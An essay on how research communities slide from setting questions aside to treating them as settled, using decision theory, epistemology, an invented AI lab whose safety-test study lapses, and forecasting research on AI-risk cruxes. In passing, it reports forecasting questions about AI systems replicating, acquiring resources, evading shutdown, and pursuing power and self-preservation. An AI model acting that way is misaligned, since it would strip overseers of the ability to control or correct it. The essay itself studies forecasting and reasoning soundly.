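# How research communities come to treat questions they set aside as settled

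## Setting a question aside and answering it

Research groups may stop working on a question before they answer it because it costs too much to study, looks too hard or seems able to wait. Stopping for such reasons is ordinary and often sensible. It becomes a problem if the group later plans, builds or publishes as though it had found an answer. No field has an established literature on this problem or a standard name for it. The explanations come from decision theory, the philosophy of inquiry, the psychology of judgment and the sociology of science.

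In an invented example, a laboratory that builds AI systems runs safety tests on each system before release. The tests take place under artificial conditions, and some of the staff wonder whether a system that passes them will also behave well with customers. To find out, a team begins a study that will follow released systems for a year and compare their behaviour with their test scores. The study is slow and needs four people, and in a busy spring the head of research moves all four to other work before they have learned anything about the answer. Two years later, the laboratory's planners are deciding how much checking the next system needs. They write that the safety tests predict behaviour in real use, and they cut a period of supervised trial for that reason. They write this in good faith, because some of them joined after the study stopped and the others remember only that there was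 a study.

### The terms

*Crux*, by Bensinger, Raemon and gjm on the web forum LessWrong, defines a crux for a belief as a second belief such that changing your mind about it would change your mind a lot about the first. If we widen this to cover actions, a crux is a question whose answer would change what someone believes or does about a larger question. For the planners, the larger question is whether the next system can go out without a supervised trial. Whether the tests predict behaviour is a crux for that question only if learning that they don't would have made the planners keep the trial. If they would have cut the trial anyway, the question may be interesting, but it isn't a crux for them.

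To set a question aside, or deprioritize it, is to stop working on it for reasons such as cost, difficulty or urgency, rather than because evidence has answered it. In *Inquiry and Belief*, a paper on what it takes to close a question, Friedman (2019) writes that someone who drops a question may keep "some spread of credences over answers" (a credence is the probability that a person or group gives to a claim) and no longer ask it. Friedman calls such a person "at rest" with respect to the question.

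On her account, even a high credence does not close a question. If someone tosses four fair coins out of sight, the probability that they did not all land heads is 15 in 16. A person can hold exactly that credence and still reasonably wonder how the coins landed, or go and look. But on her account, a rational person who believes the answer to a question is not also asking it.

An observer, though, can't tell a person at rest from one who is convinced, since neither is asking. Weatherson (2024), in *Inquiry*, offers a better sign that an observer can check, holding that treating something as settled is most fundamentally a willingness to start new inquiries from it. The laboratory's staff were at rest for two years, and then the planners used one answer as a premise. In the sense that matters here, a group treats a question as settled when its later decisions rely on one answer as if the question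 had been answered, though no evidence has answered it.

Decision weight is how much a possibility counts in a choice. It should reflect both the credence in that possibility and the stakes if it is true. Suppose the laboratory's staff, if asked, would give a credence of 0.5 to the claim that the tests predict behaviour well. Suppose also that cutting the trial gains 10 units of value if the claim is true and loses 40 if it is false. The expected value of cutting the trial is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 40 = −15, so the trial should stay. Planners who treat the question as settled cut the trial because they count only the gain of 10 and leave out the expected loss of 20 from the possibility that the tests mislead.

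Betting also shows the size of the error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* links credence to price: someone with credence *a* in a claim can accept paying up to $100 × *a* for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. At a credence of 0.5 the ticket is worth $50, and the planners in effect paid $100. This link has known weaknesses. A person who hates the anxiety of gambling may turn down a bet she thinks is good, so her betting understates her confidence. In an organisation, actions can instead overstate confidence, because people may act on a claim as if it were certain when nobody's credence in it is anywhere near 1. It would therefore be a mistake to infer the planners' credence from their plan.

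### Attention and credence

How much work people put into a question is distinct from how likely they think each possible answer is. The philosopher of science Larry Laudan drew a related distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it, which *Rationally warranted promise* revisits and refines. A physicist can spend years on a theory she thinks is probably false because it would matter a great deal if it were true. She can also stop working on a theory without thinking it any less likely to be true.

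Bayesian epistemology, the study of how degrees of belief ought to behave, can explain exactly why a change in attention gives no reason for a change in credence. Under conditionalization, its rule for learning from evidence, a person drops her credence in every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they again sum to 1. Suppose the laboratory's staff have a credence of 0.5 that the tests predict behaviour well, 0.3 that they catch only some kinds of failure, and 0.2 that they predict nothing. If the year-long study had ruled out the last possibility, the staff would have divided the other two credences by 0.8 to get 0.625 and 0.375. The ratio between them would still be 5 to 3, because that result would not favour either possibility over the other.

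The cancelled study produced no evidence, so a credence of 0.5 should stay at 0.5 however many years go by. By contrast, during the solar eclipse of 1919, astronomers observed the Sun deflecting light, as Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts. This gave physicists a strong reason to raise their credence in the theory, because the result surprised them.

The cancellation can itself be evidence, if it was more likely under one answer than under another. If the head of research would have moved those four people that spring whether or not the tests predict well, the cancellation was equally likely either way, and by Bayes' theorem the odds stay the same. But suppose some early data had come in, making her twice as likely to cancel if the tests predict well as if they do not. Then the cancellation doubles the odds, and a colleague who began at 0.5 and knew how she made her decision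 should move to two-thirds. That is still well short of what the planners wrote. (At two-thirds, cutting the trial still has a negative expected value, of about −7.) Similarly, two years of use by customers without a reported failure count for very little unless somebody was placed to notice one.

Decision weight, however, can change even when credence does not. In *Zetetic Epistemology*, Friedman (2020) describes walking along a waterfront, wondering what the "S.S." in boats' names stands for, and dropping the question to get on with her walk. The next week she wins a boat and has to name it, so she looks up the answer. She had learned nothing more about the question in the meantime, but she now had a decision to make that depended on it. Similarly, when a laboratory's systems go from a hundred users to a million, the old question about its tests matters far more, even without new evidence,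 and the laboratory has reason to reconsider whether to study it.

### A test in three parts

A question has gone from set aside to treated as settled when all of the following hold:

1. The group dropped the question for reasons other than evidence about its answer.
2. Later decisions rely on one answer.
3. No adequate evidence arrived in between.

The first part is to check whether the reason for stopping would have been just as good if the opposite answer were true. Slowness, boredom and lack of reward are equally good reasons either way. *Theoretical mathematics*, an essay on mathematical work that runs ahead of rigorous proof, describes how a "dead area" often forms when theorists claim full credit for such work, because other mathematicians then have little incentive to go back and clean it up. Their reluctance has no bearing on whether the unproved claims are true. Motives are often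 mixed. If a team drops a study partly because it is expensive and partly because the first results looked fine, the first results deserve some weight, but the expense deserves none.

The second part matters because plenty of questions lapse harmlessly. Biologists argued for decades about how often new species form without geographical separation. Kovaka and Novick (2024) argue in *Relative Frequency Controversies and the Growth of Biological Knowledge* that disputes over how frequent a process is in nature rarely end in an answer. Scientists typically lose interest and move on, and in this dispute some have urged their colleagues to stop sorting speciation events into the two kinds. If no later work relies on a particular frequency, nobody is treating the question as settled. In 1963, when Ernst Mayr called geographic speciation "the almost exclusive mode of speciation among animals", the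 accepted view was that separation is nearly always necessary. A biologist who built a model on that assumption today because it was accepted then would, by contrast, be treating the question as settled. Theoretical work in the 1980s showed that the conditions for speciation without separation are less restrictive than biologists had supposed, and biologists have since found cases of it using molecular methods.

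The third part is the hardest to apply, and the first difficulty is deciding who has to have the evidence. Ross (2020), in *How Intellectual Communities Progress*, argues that a community settles a question by acquiring compelling evidence and keeping it where later inquirers can use it. He imagines three logicians who prove new theorems, tell nobody, and die in a balloon accident with their laptops on board, so their community makes no progress. He also imagines a biologist who publishes a sound study of how far the male midge ranges for food. She dies, and everyone who read the paper dies or forgets it. Another biologist later finds it with a quick search. Ross thinks the question stayed settled throughout.

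Philosophers disagree about whether the community still knew the answer in the years when no individual did. Jennifer Lackey holds that it was only in a position to know. She argues that it hardly seems rational to prescribe a drug because a paper that nobody remembers once found it safe. For the test, a published and findable study counts as evidence that arrived. If an outside group had published the laboratory's missing study during those two years, the planners' sentence would have had support. The planners would have been careless not to consult it, but that is a different failing from writing a sentence that has no support.

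A community can also have some evidence for an answer without having enough to settle the question. When Galileo reported in 1610 that the Moon has mountains and craters, his evidence divided scholars. Ross counts this as progress because the community had acquired evidence and raised its credence in the right answer, though it was still far from a settled belief. A group in that position should let its decisions reflect the higher credence without treating the question as settled.

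What makes evidence adequate in kind is easier to see from a domestic example of Weatherson's. A man who wonders whether his good kitchen scale still works cannot find out by weighing his coffee on it and trusting the number. He has to use another scale, and even a worse one will do, because the second scale has some chance of giving a different reading if the first has failed. If the planners had defended their sentence by pointing to a long run of excellent safety scores, they would have been using the scale to check itself. (The example belongs to an argument against Friedman. Weatherson thinks that people can sensibly inquire into what they already know, as an inspector does who makes a random check on premises he passed a few days earlier. If he is right, the fact that a group still runs checks does not show that it regards the question as open.)

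Checking whether a question has been answered takes careful reading and has proved difficult to automate. *Rebuilding a Field's Open-Problem Catalog from the Literature* (2026) describes a system that links a curated list of a field's open problems to evidence from a bibliographic index. The component that judges whether a problem has been solved got 9 of 41 judgements right, so the system only proposes changes of status, with the evidence attached. The paper also reports that a refutation is possible only where the statement of the problem names its claim, which applies well beyond catalogues. No study could answer "Are our tests any good?" because the question is too vague, but one could answer "Do test scores predict the rate of harmful behaviour in the first year of use?", and somebody could later check whether one had.

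### What the test leaves out

Scholars who study scientific controversies often speak of "closure", but as *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987) points out, the word doesn't distinguish a controversy that ends in final resolution from one that ends short of resolution or truth. Four situations in particular look like the laboratory's but are different.

One way a question closes is through evidence. Measurement has established that mercury boils at about 356°C, so chemists don't research its boiling point and rely on that figure without questioning it.

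A question can also go unanswered because nobody ever raised it. Biologists had spent years debating whether extravagant mating displays advertise good genes or appeal to arbitrary tastes before Mary Jane West-Eberhard proposed in 1984 that the tastes might come from sensory preferences the animals already had. Her idea was new, so nobody had forgotten an earlier question. A group guards against this kind of gap by thinking of more possibilities, whereas the laboratory only needed to remember what it had once asked.

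Deliberate suppression involves someone who knows, or fears, the answer. If the head of research had hidden bad early results so that the trial could go ahead, the planners' sentence would read the same, but the explanation would be concealment, which an account of honest forgetting would not cover.

The last case is an assumption that everyone still recognises as an assumption. The planners could have written, "We assume, without having checked, that the safety tests predict behaviour in real use." Working assumptions like this are a normal part of research. *some thoughts on deference and inside view models*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends keeping a map of all the steps in an argument that one has not worked through or is taking on faith, and this sentence would belong on that map. But if a planner copies it into the next plan and cuts "We assume, without having checked,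 that" to save space, the assumption is no longer marked as one, and the result is the sentence that the laboratory's planners actually wrote.

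## When a question is not worth studying now

Cancelling the laboratory's year-long study may have been a good decision at the time, however the planners later interpreted it. Whether it was depends on the value of information, which is how much better the laboratory could expect its decisions to turn out if it studied the question first. If the study costs more than that improvement is worth, the question isn't worth studying now, even if it is interesting.

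### What an answer is worth

In another invented example, a water company has to choose a site for a storage tank. Plan A is to build on a cheap hillside site. If the ground there is firm (call this claim H), the tank is worth 100 to the company. If it isn't, the tank will crack and the company will lose 100. Plan B is to build on a more expensive bedrock site, which is worth 50 whether or not H is true. The engineers have a credence of 0.8 in H, so plan A has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60, which is 10 more than plan B. They could find out for certain whether H is true by doing a full ground survey, which would cost 35.

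If they knew the answer before choosing, they would build on the hillside if it was firm and on the bedrock if it wasn't. They can expect 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90 from choosing that way, which is 30 more than plan A gives them. This difference is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). In general,

EVPI = Σₕ P(h) · maxₐ U(a, h) − maxₐ Σₕ P(h) · U(a, h)

where h stands for each possible answer, a for each available plan, and U(a, h) for the value of plan a if h is the answer. The first term takes the best plan for each answer and then averages. The second averages first and then takes the single best plan. Since the survey costs 35 and is worth 30, the engineers are right to set the question aside and plan for the hillside.

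Most studies only shift credences. If a study can return several results s, and each leads to updated credences P(h | s), then the expected value of this imperfect information (EVI) is

EVI = Σₛ P(s) · maxₐ Σₕ P(h | s) · U(a, h) − maxₐ Σₕ P(h) · U(a, h)

The expected value of the information from an imperfect study never exceeds the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). A group that wouldn't pay 35 for a certain answer can therefore refuse any weaker study at the same price without further calculation.

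Before building starts, the council allows houses directly below the hillside. A cracked tank would now flood them, so a failure would lose 300 instead of 100. There is no new evidence about the ground, so the credence in H is still 0.8, but plan A is now worth only 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. Plan B is still worth 50. Choosing a plan after learning whether H is true is still worth 90, so the survey is now worth 40. Surveying first nets 55 after the survey's cost, which makes it the best of the three options.

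Suppose, though, that the company's planners have meanwhile come to treat H as certain. They no longer consider the possibility of failure, so they value plan A at 100 however much a failure would cost. They see no value in a survey and keep plan A. By the engineers' credence, plan A is worth 30 less than moving to the bedrock and 35 less than surveying first.

| | Failure costs 100 | Failure costs 300 | Failure costs 300, H treated as certain |
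|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A (hillside) | 60 | 20 | 100 |
| Plan B (bedrock) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Choosing with the answer in hand | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| Value of perfect information | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| Surveying first, after paying 35 | 55 | 55 | 65 |

The engineers could have worked out in advance when to reopen the question. The survey pays for itself once failure costs more than 125. Without a survey, the bedrock becomes the better site once failure costs more than 150. Writing down the first number would have given them a reopening condition.

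The value of a cheaper test depends on whether its result could change where the engineers build. If failure costs 300, building on the hillside is better than building on the bedrock only if their credence in H is above 0.875. Suppose a test with a hand drill gives the right answer 90% of the time, whatever the ground is like. A good result would raise their credence from 0.8 to 0.97 and they would build on the hillside, which makes the test worth 29. If the drill is right only 60% of the time, a good result would raise their credence to 0.86 and a bad one would lower it to 0.73. They would build on the bedrock in either case, so the test is worth nothing, even though its results are evidence about the ground.

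### Good's theorem

The philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should gather new evidence if a probability is only ever relative to the evidence one already has. In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), the statistician I. J. Good proved that evidence that takes no money or effort to gather never lowers the expected value of a decision.

Good's argument starts from the plan that looks best now. That plan will still be available after a study, so whatever the study finds, the best plan by the updated credences will be at least as good as the old one. This also holds on average across the possible results, weighted by their present probabilities. The old plan's average is its expected value today, because updated credences average out to present ones. Studying first therefore has at least as high an expected value as acting now, and a higher one if any result with a nonzero probability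 would make another plan better.

The proof needs several conditions. The evidence must take no money, time or other resources to gather. The available plans and their payoffs must be the same whether or not anyone looks, which fails if, say, a landowner sees the surveyors at work and raises the price. The person must expect to update by conditionalization and then choose the plan with the highest expected value. The philosopher Lara Buchak has shown that people who give extra weight to bad outcomes, and so don't maximise expected value, can have reason to decline free evidence. Even when these conditions hold, the guarantee covers only expected value, so a particular result can still mislead.

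Organisations can easily break the condition on updating. Suppose the company gets the 60% drill test for free, and its managers take a good result as proof that the hillside is firm. They will get a good result 56% of the time and build on the hillside. But after a good result, their credence that the hillside is firm should be only 0.86, and at that credence the bedrock is still the better choice. Their expected value is therefore 46, compared with 50 if they had not tested.

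### Which reasons are evidence

If all of Good's conditions hold except that evidence is free, a group has two good reasons to leave a question alone: nothing it could learn would change its plans, or finding the answer would take more resources than the answer is worth. Neither reason is evidence about what the answer is. People also give other reasons, some of which are evidence.

If the bedrock site were worth 150, the company would build there whatever the hillside was like, so the engineers could drop the question of the hillside's state without having learned anything about it. They would have to return to it if somebody else bought the bedrock site. Setting a question aside because no decision depends on it is easy to misuse. The planners who treated H as certain could sincerely say that no decision depended on the survey, because by their figures none did. Before accepting that reason,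 a group should work out what it would do if the unwelcome answer were true.

A question that costs too much to answer today may cost less later. If a drilling contractor comes to work next door and offers the survey for 25, the survey becomes worth doing even if the stakes haven't changed.

"Intractable" can mean that nobody has tried because nobody can see how to begin, which leaves credences where they were. It can also mean that people have tried and failed, and then the failure may tell them something. Suppose the engineers have a credence of 0.3 that an old mine shaft lies under another of the company's sites. A radar search has a 50% chance of finding a shaft if there is one, and never reports a shaft that isn't there. If the search finds nothing, Bayes' theorem gives

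P(shaft | nothing found) = (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) ≈ 0.18

If the company doesn't search, the credence stays at 0.3. A manager could truthfully write "we have no evidence of a shaft" in either case, and a reader couldn't tell which number to use.

How far the credence should fall depends on how good the search was. If the search had a 10% chance of detecting a shaft that was there, the credence falls only to 0.28. If it had a 90% chance, the credence falls to 0.04. After one failed search with a 50% chance, the credence is 0.18, and a second, independent failure at 50% would lower it to about 0.10. But if the first search failed because radar can't penetrate the clay on that site, repeating it would not lower the credence further. A team that gives up because it cannot build a radar has no new reason to think there is no shaft.

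When people set a question aside because it is another team's job, their decision is not evidence about the answer. If the other team reports nothing, that is evidence that there is nothing to find, but only if the team probably looked, had a fair chance of finding something, and would have reported it.

### How much would near-term answers change forecasts of AI risk?

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure how informative real questions are. Its two studies concern a large disagreement about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe for humanity by 2100.

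In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran an eight-week adversarial collaboration with 22 people in April and May 2023. The eleven "skeptics" were nine superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) and two domain experts. The eleven "concerned" were all domain experts. The two sides had to summarise each other's views and look together for cruxes, mostly events that would or wouldn't happen by 2030. They and the researchers suggested about 250. Participants then gave ten-minute forecasts on 33 questions and spent about an hour on each of four.

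For each question, participants estimated how likely the event, c, was and how likely an existential catastrophe, U, would be if it happened. The researchers derived the probability of U if the event did not happen. They scored a question by how far its answer would be expected to move a person's belief:

score = P(c) · D(P(U | c) ‖ P(U)) + P(not c) · D(P(U | not c) ‖ P(U))

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a yes-or-no question, D(q ‖ p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)). The researchers then divided the score by the highest one possible for that person, which is the score of a question whose answer would tell her for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For example, someone might think the catastrophe is 25% likely and a certain event is 20% likely, and expect to change her estimate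 for the catastrophe to 6.2% if the event happens and 29.7% if it doesn't. The question of whether the event will happen then scores about 5% of the maximum.

The researchers call this score "value of information", but it differs from the EVPI and EVI because it doesn't include payoffs. The drill test that is right 60% of the time would score 2.6% of the maximum, but it is worth nothing to the water company. One skeptic wrote that there should be "no difference in the policy response" to a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity. For someone with that view, a question whose answer moved her from 25% to 1% would be extremely informative but would not help her choose a policy. A low score is also no reason to drop a question, because a small shift in belief can matter a lot if the stakes are high or the credence is near a threshold.

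The scores were low. Among questions resolving by 2030, the best one for the concerned group was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say they had halved their estimate of the risk, with a median score of 2.4% of the maximum. The best one for the skeptics was whether the median superforecaster would come to put extinction from AI at 5% or more, with a median score of 1.2%. So the most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. When the researchers used each participant's own best question instead, the medians were 5.3% for the concerned group and 9.5% for the skeptics.

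Another measure, the "value of discrimination", is how much an answer is expected to narrow the gap between two people. One of the highest-scoring questions on this measure was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading systems can replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade shutdown. For the median pair, the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

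Part of the reason is that a person's present credence has to equal the average of the credences they expect to hold later, so a skeptic at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of ever rising above 1%. The median skeptic would have gone from 0.1% to 1% if METR reported those capabilities, but put the chance of such a report at 1%. The two groups were also unsure about different things. A theoretical solution to the alignment problem, accepted by most people who had thought carefully about it, would have lowered the median concerned participant's credence from 25% to 2% and left the median skeptic's unchanged.

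Nor did eight weeks of argument bring the groups together. The skeptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts put it down to how policymakers and the public were responding to AI. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation. (Such projects don't always leave people unmoved: *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of participating scholars described some change in belief and 24% described none, while most of the others called it complicated.)

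Six questions had no value for the median person in either group, including whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before deployment. Some of them may have scored zero because they were badly worded. Both groups thought it was important to know whether AI systems pursue power and self-preservation as a means to other goals, but a question about four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this scored zero. One participant expected such demonstrations to be easy to produce. A group that ranked its questions by these scores could drop an important one because it was badly worded.

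In the second study, *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. They asked each for events that were at least 10% likely and would shift the person's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events, showing how much each would raise or lower the probability of what comes after it. The interviews yielded 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, then about 20 minutes on each of 13 shortlisted questions. Eleven concerned experts rated random subsets of the shortlist, so only four to six of them saw each question.

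The researchers also had the superforecasters rate ten of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025), though both averages were low. The superforecasters' top question was whether, by 2050, AI systems would unintentionally kill more than a million people and the world would respond ineffectually. It scored 6.3% of the maximum, while the best of the popular questions scored 0.28%. Their top question for 2030, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems would be keeping large numbers of people from accessing their money, voting, moving freely or using the internet.

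One superforecaster accounts for most of that 3.6%. They thought the event only 0.5% likely, but if it happened they would have raised their estimate of the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, which gives a score of 25%. The other seven superforecasters' scores averaged about half a percent. None of the differences between the superforecasters' average scores for individual questions was statistically significant. The experts' highest-scoring question about 2030 scored only 1.3%, but two of their questions about 2070 scored 10% and 15%, as one might expect of events so much closer to 2100.

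Several answers together could change people's estimates more than a single answer would. Seven of the superforecasters also considered combinations of four warning signs. If all four appeared, their average estimate would rise from 0.94% to about 10%, and if none did, it would fall to about 0.3%. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask about combinations, so their figure of about 5% applies to one answer at a time.

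Newer results give some reason to think the 2023 scores were too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares 169 people's forecasts from 2022 with the outcomes of 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. The skeptics came from the same tournament. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress. If the skeptics' 1% for the METR question was also an underestimate, that question was more informative than it looked.

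In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. Despite this fivefold difference, if slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities and were equally likely, learning which was true would score only about 7% of the maximum on the institute's earlier measure. Near-term evidence may be more informative when the outcome is also near. In the institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, biology and biosecurity experts expected the risk of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028 to rise substantially if language models passed certain performance tests.

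The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the same people twice, nine months apart, to forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a scale that goes up to 10. The second time, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). This is weaker evidence of fixed opinions than it sounds, because one point on that scale is the difference between an impact like electricity's and one like agriculture's.

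### Rules of thumb

Research groups rarely have such numbers and can't stop to produce them for every question. McCaslin and colleagues name the labour involved as a main limitation of their method. A busy head of research with forty open questions will reasonably use rules of thumb, such as dropping the questions that don't affect any current decision or those that would take longest to answer.

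But rough numbers are often enough. With failure at 300, the ground survey is worth its price of 35 at any credence between 0.7 and 0.9, so the engineers needn't argue over whether 0.8 is exactly right. A group already committed to a plan can get by with one multiplication: the chance that the plan is wrong, times what it would lose by having chosen it over the alternative. For the hillside this is 0.2 × 150 = 30 at first, which is less than the survey costs. After the council allows the houses it is 0.2 × 350 = 70, or twice the cost. (The 70 overstates what the survey is worth, since the company could move to the bedrock without one, but it does show that the plan needs another look.)

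Guessing which questions matter may work less well. To draw up their shortlist, McCaslin et al. asked colleagues who knew the concerned experts' views well to rate questions on their behalf, but these ratings were a poor guide to the experts' own. A question about AI systems buying goods on their own, which the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half of the early ratings, came second among the experts' questions for 2030. With so few experts per question, some of that could be chance.

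Treating H as true is also a rule of thumb, and it works as long as failure costs less than 125. Until then, an engineer who remembers the 0.8 and a planner who has rounded it up to 1 will both skip the survey and choose the hillside. The tank would hold four times out of five, so the planner is unlikely to learn from experience that she is relying on a shortcut. Once the houses are there, the engineer can redo the calculation with her 0.8, but the planner has no reason to think one is needed.

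## Working assumptions and beliefs

The water company's engineer and its planner both choose the hillside, but philosophers would describe them differently. The engineer accepts that the ground is firm, meaning she uses the claim as a premise for choosing a site, while the planner believes that it is firm.

### Accepting a claim and believing it

L. Jonathan Cohen drew this distinction at length in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). For Cohen, to believe a claim is to be disposed to feel that it is true when one thinks about the matter. To accept it is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise in deciding what to do or think, whether or not one feels it to be true. People can choose what they accept but not what they believe, so a defence lawyer who thinks her client is guilty can still accept his innocence for the length of the trial. Someone who accepts a set of premises must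 also accept whatever she sees follows from them. An engineer who accepts that the ground is firm, for example, has to accept that ordinary foundations will do, and a colleague who later looks at her drawings may not find the premise written anywhere.

Michael Bratman's *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context*, from the same year, ties acceptance to particular occasions. Suppose someone is deciding whether she can afford to do a large building project all at once, and each contractor has given her a range of likely costs. To be safe, she assumes each will charge the top of the range. If a friend offered her a bet on the final bill, she would guess lower, because she doesn't believe they will all charge the maximum. Bratman holds that a reasonable person's beliefs at a given time depend on her evidence and are the same in every context, but what she accepts can vary between contexts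 for practical reasons, such as the harm a mistake would do or the need to keep a plan simple. A working assumption is a claim someone accepts in this sense.

In *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment* (2014), Jacob Ross (a different philosopher from the Ross of the balloon accident) and Mark Schroeder argue that to believe a claim is, at least in part, to be disposed to treat it as true in one's reasoning, automatically and by default. To treat a claim as true is to compare plans only by how well they would turn out if it were true, as the water company's planners did when they valued the hillside at 100. Ross and Schroeder think people need such defaults because nobody has time to weigh every possibility. On their account, a believer who notices that a mistake would have very bad consequences may set the default aside and consider that she could be wrong, while still believing the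 claim.

On Bratman's view, the planner's mistake was to use a premise outside the context in which she had reason to accept it. On Ross and Schroeder's view, she may have come to believe the premise by habit, if she began every calculation for two years with "the ground is firm" and at some point no longer had to decide to do so. Labeling the premise "assumption" would guard against the first mistake, but it would help less against habit, because people stop reading labels they see every day.

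### From one to the other

The worry about working assumptions can be set out as an argument:

1. People with limited time and memory have to hold some claims fixed in order to reason at all.
2. They have good reason to hold each claim fixed for one purpose only.
3. The claim travels further than the note of its purpose.
4. So it arrives in other people's reasoning as a belief.

Ten open yes-or-no questions allow 1,024 combinations of answers, and twenty allow more than a million, which supports the claim that people need fixed assumptions. People can use credences instead for a few questions at a time, but only by fixing the others. The engineer could reason with her 0.8 with little effort because she was considering only one uncertain question. She had to take for granted that the price of steel would hold, that the council's map was right, and a great deal else.

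It is less clear that each assumption is good for only one purpose. Surveyors treat the Earth as flat when they measure a building plot, and the error is harmless for practically anything anyone might build there. An assumption can have a very wide range of safe uses, but there is still a limit, which depends, as with the hillside, on how much harm a mistake would do.

Whether a claim is repeated with its assumptions varies between fields. Mathematicians who prove a theorem from an unproved conjecture name the conjecture in the theorem, so anyone who quotes the theorem correctly quotes the condition too. In other fields, writers often drop hedges when they cite each other's work. Inside an organisation, only someone who has since left may remember that an assumption was made.

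One objection to the final step is that using a claim isn't the same as believing it. A nurse may follow a hospital rule while doubting the theory behind it, and Cohen and Bratman would say she merely accepts the theory at work. This makes no difference to her patients, since she treats them as a believer would. But it affects how easily the hospital could abandon the theory, because a doubter needs less persuading. The person who receives the claim may also have her own evidence for it, in which case her belief is justified however the claim reached her. So what the argument describes can happen to an assumption but doesn't have to.

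### A model of research built on assumptions

Ellis and Spiegler (2025), in *Identifying Assumptions and Research Dynamics*, worked out mathematically what happens to a research community that relies on identifying assumptions to interpret its results. An identifying assumption is a claim about how the data arose that lets researchers draw a definite answer from them. For example, researchers who compare test scores in large and small classes may assume that schools assigned pupils to classes at random. If that is true, a difference in scores shows the effect of class size.

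In the model, the community gets a series of opportunities to run studies, each with a known flaw of size θ. The identifying assumption is that θ is zero. The community compares the results it would expect given the actual flaw with those it would expect without the flaw. If the two differ by more than a tolerance K, it skips the study. Otherwise it runs the study and updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem as if the flaw were exactly zero. It never reconsiders whether the assumption was reasonable.

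One of Ellis and Spiegler's examples is an experiment on altruism. The result of each study is

s = ω₁ + θω₂ + ε

where ω₁ is how altruistic people really are, ω₂ is how much they want to look altruistic to the experimenter, θ (between 0 and 1) is how far the design fails to remove that second motive, and ε is random noise with a variance of 1. A single study can't separate ω₁ from θω₂ however many people take part, so the community assumes that θ = 0. It measures how far this is from the truth with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure that the Forecasting Research Institute used to score its questions. Here that comes to

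D = ½ [ θ²(σ₂² + m₂²)/(1 + σ₁²) − ln(1 + θ²σ₂²/(1 + σ₁²)) ]

where σ₁² is the variance of the community's belief about ω₁ (how unsure it is), and m₂ and σ₂² are the mean and variance of its belief about ω₂.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose m₂ and σ₂² are both 1, K is about 0.086, and the community starts out very unsure about altruism, with σ₁² = 3. It will then carry out any study with a flaw of up to 0.8. After one study, σ₁² falls to 0.75, and the largest flaw the community will tolerate falls to 0.53. As the community grows more certain, this limit approaches 0.4, and research slows but never stops. The community becomes stricter because it has a clearer idea of what the result should be, so a flaw of a given size makes a more noticeable difference.

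In the long run, the community becomes certain that the answer is ω₁ plus ω₂ times the average flaw in the studies it carried out. If flaws of every size from 0 to 1 are equally common, that average is 0.2. Suppose that the true value of ω₁ is 1 and that of ω₂ is 2. The community ends up certain that ω₁ is 1.4, and further studies only confirm it. (Without any quality standard, the average flaw would be 0.5 and the community would settle on 2, so the strictness does help.)

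The community could work out the right answer, 1, from its data. Studies with a flaw of 0.1 would average 1.2 and studies with a flaw of 0.3 would average 1.6, and a straight line through those points gives 1 at a flaw of zero. The community misses this because it judges each study separately. Ellis and Spiegler think this is realistic, since researchers don't know which opportunities will come later and can't repeat the old ones. The assumption fits some fields better than others. For example, people who pool the results of many medical trials sometimes check whether the weaker trials found larger effects.

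Ellis and Spiegler also prove that a community cannot keep lowering its standards indefinitely. Whenever it might come to accept studies it would previously have rejected, there is some chance that it will later reject such studies again. In some settings, its standards never change. For example, when studies assume that no hidden factor influences both a supposed cause and its effect, the community learns nothing from them about whether this is true, so the assumption remains equally plausible however many studies are done.

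Luck can also affect which answer a community settles on. In a version of the altruism experiment with yes-or-no results, more than one final answer is possible, and the community may become certain of a value near one half when the truth is close to the maximum, even if K is small. In another example, researchers want to know two quantities but can observe only their sum, with noise. They fix one at their best estimate to learn about the other, then swap. They end up right about the sum but certain of a wrong value for each part, and their earliest observations have a lasting effect on which wrong values they reach. The economist Charles Manski calls such unwarranted confidence "incredible certitude", and Ellis and Spiegler show that it is typical of the models they study.

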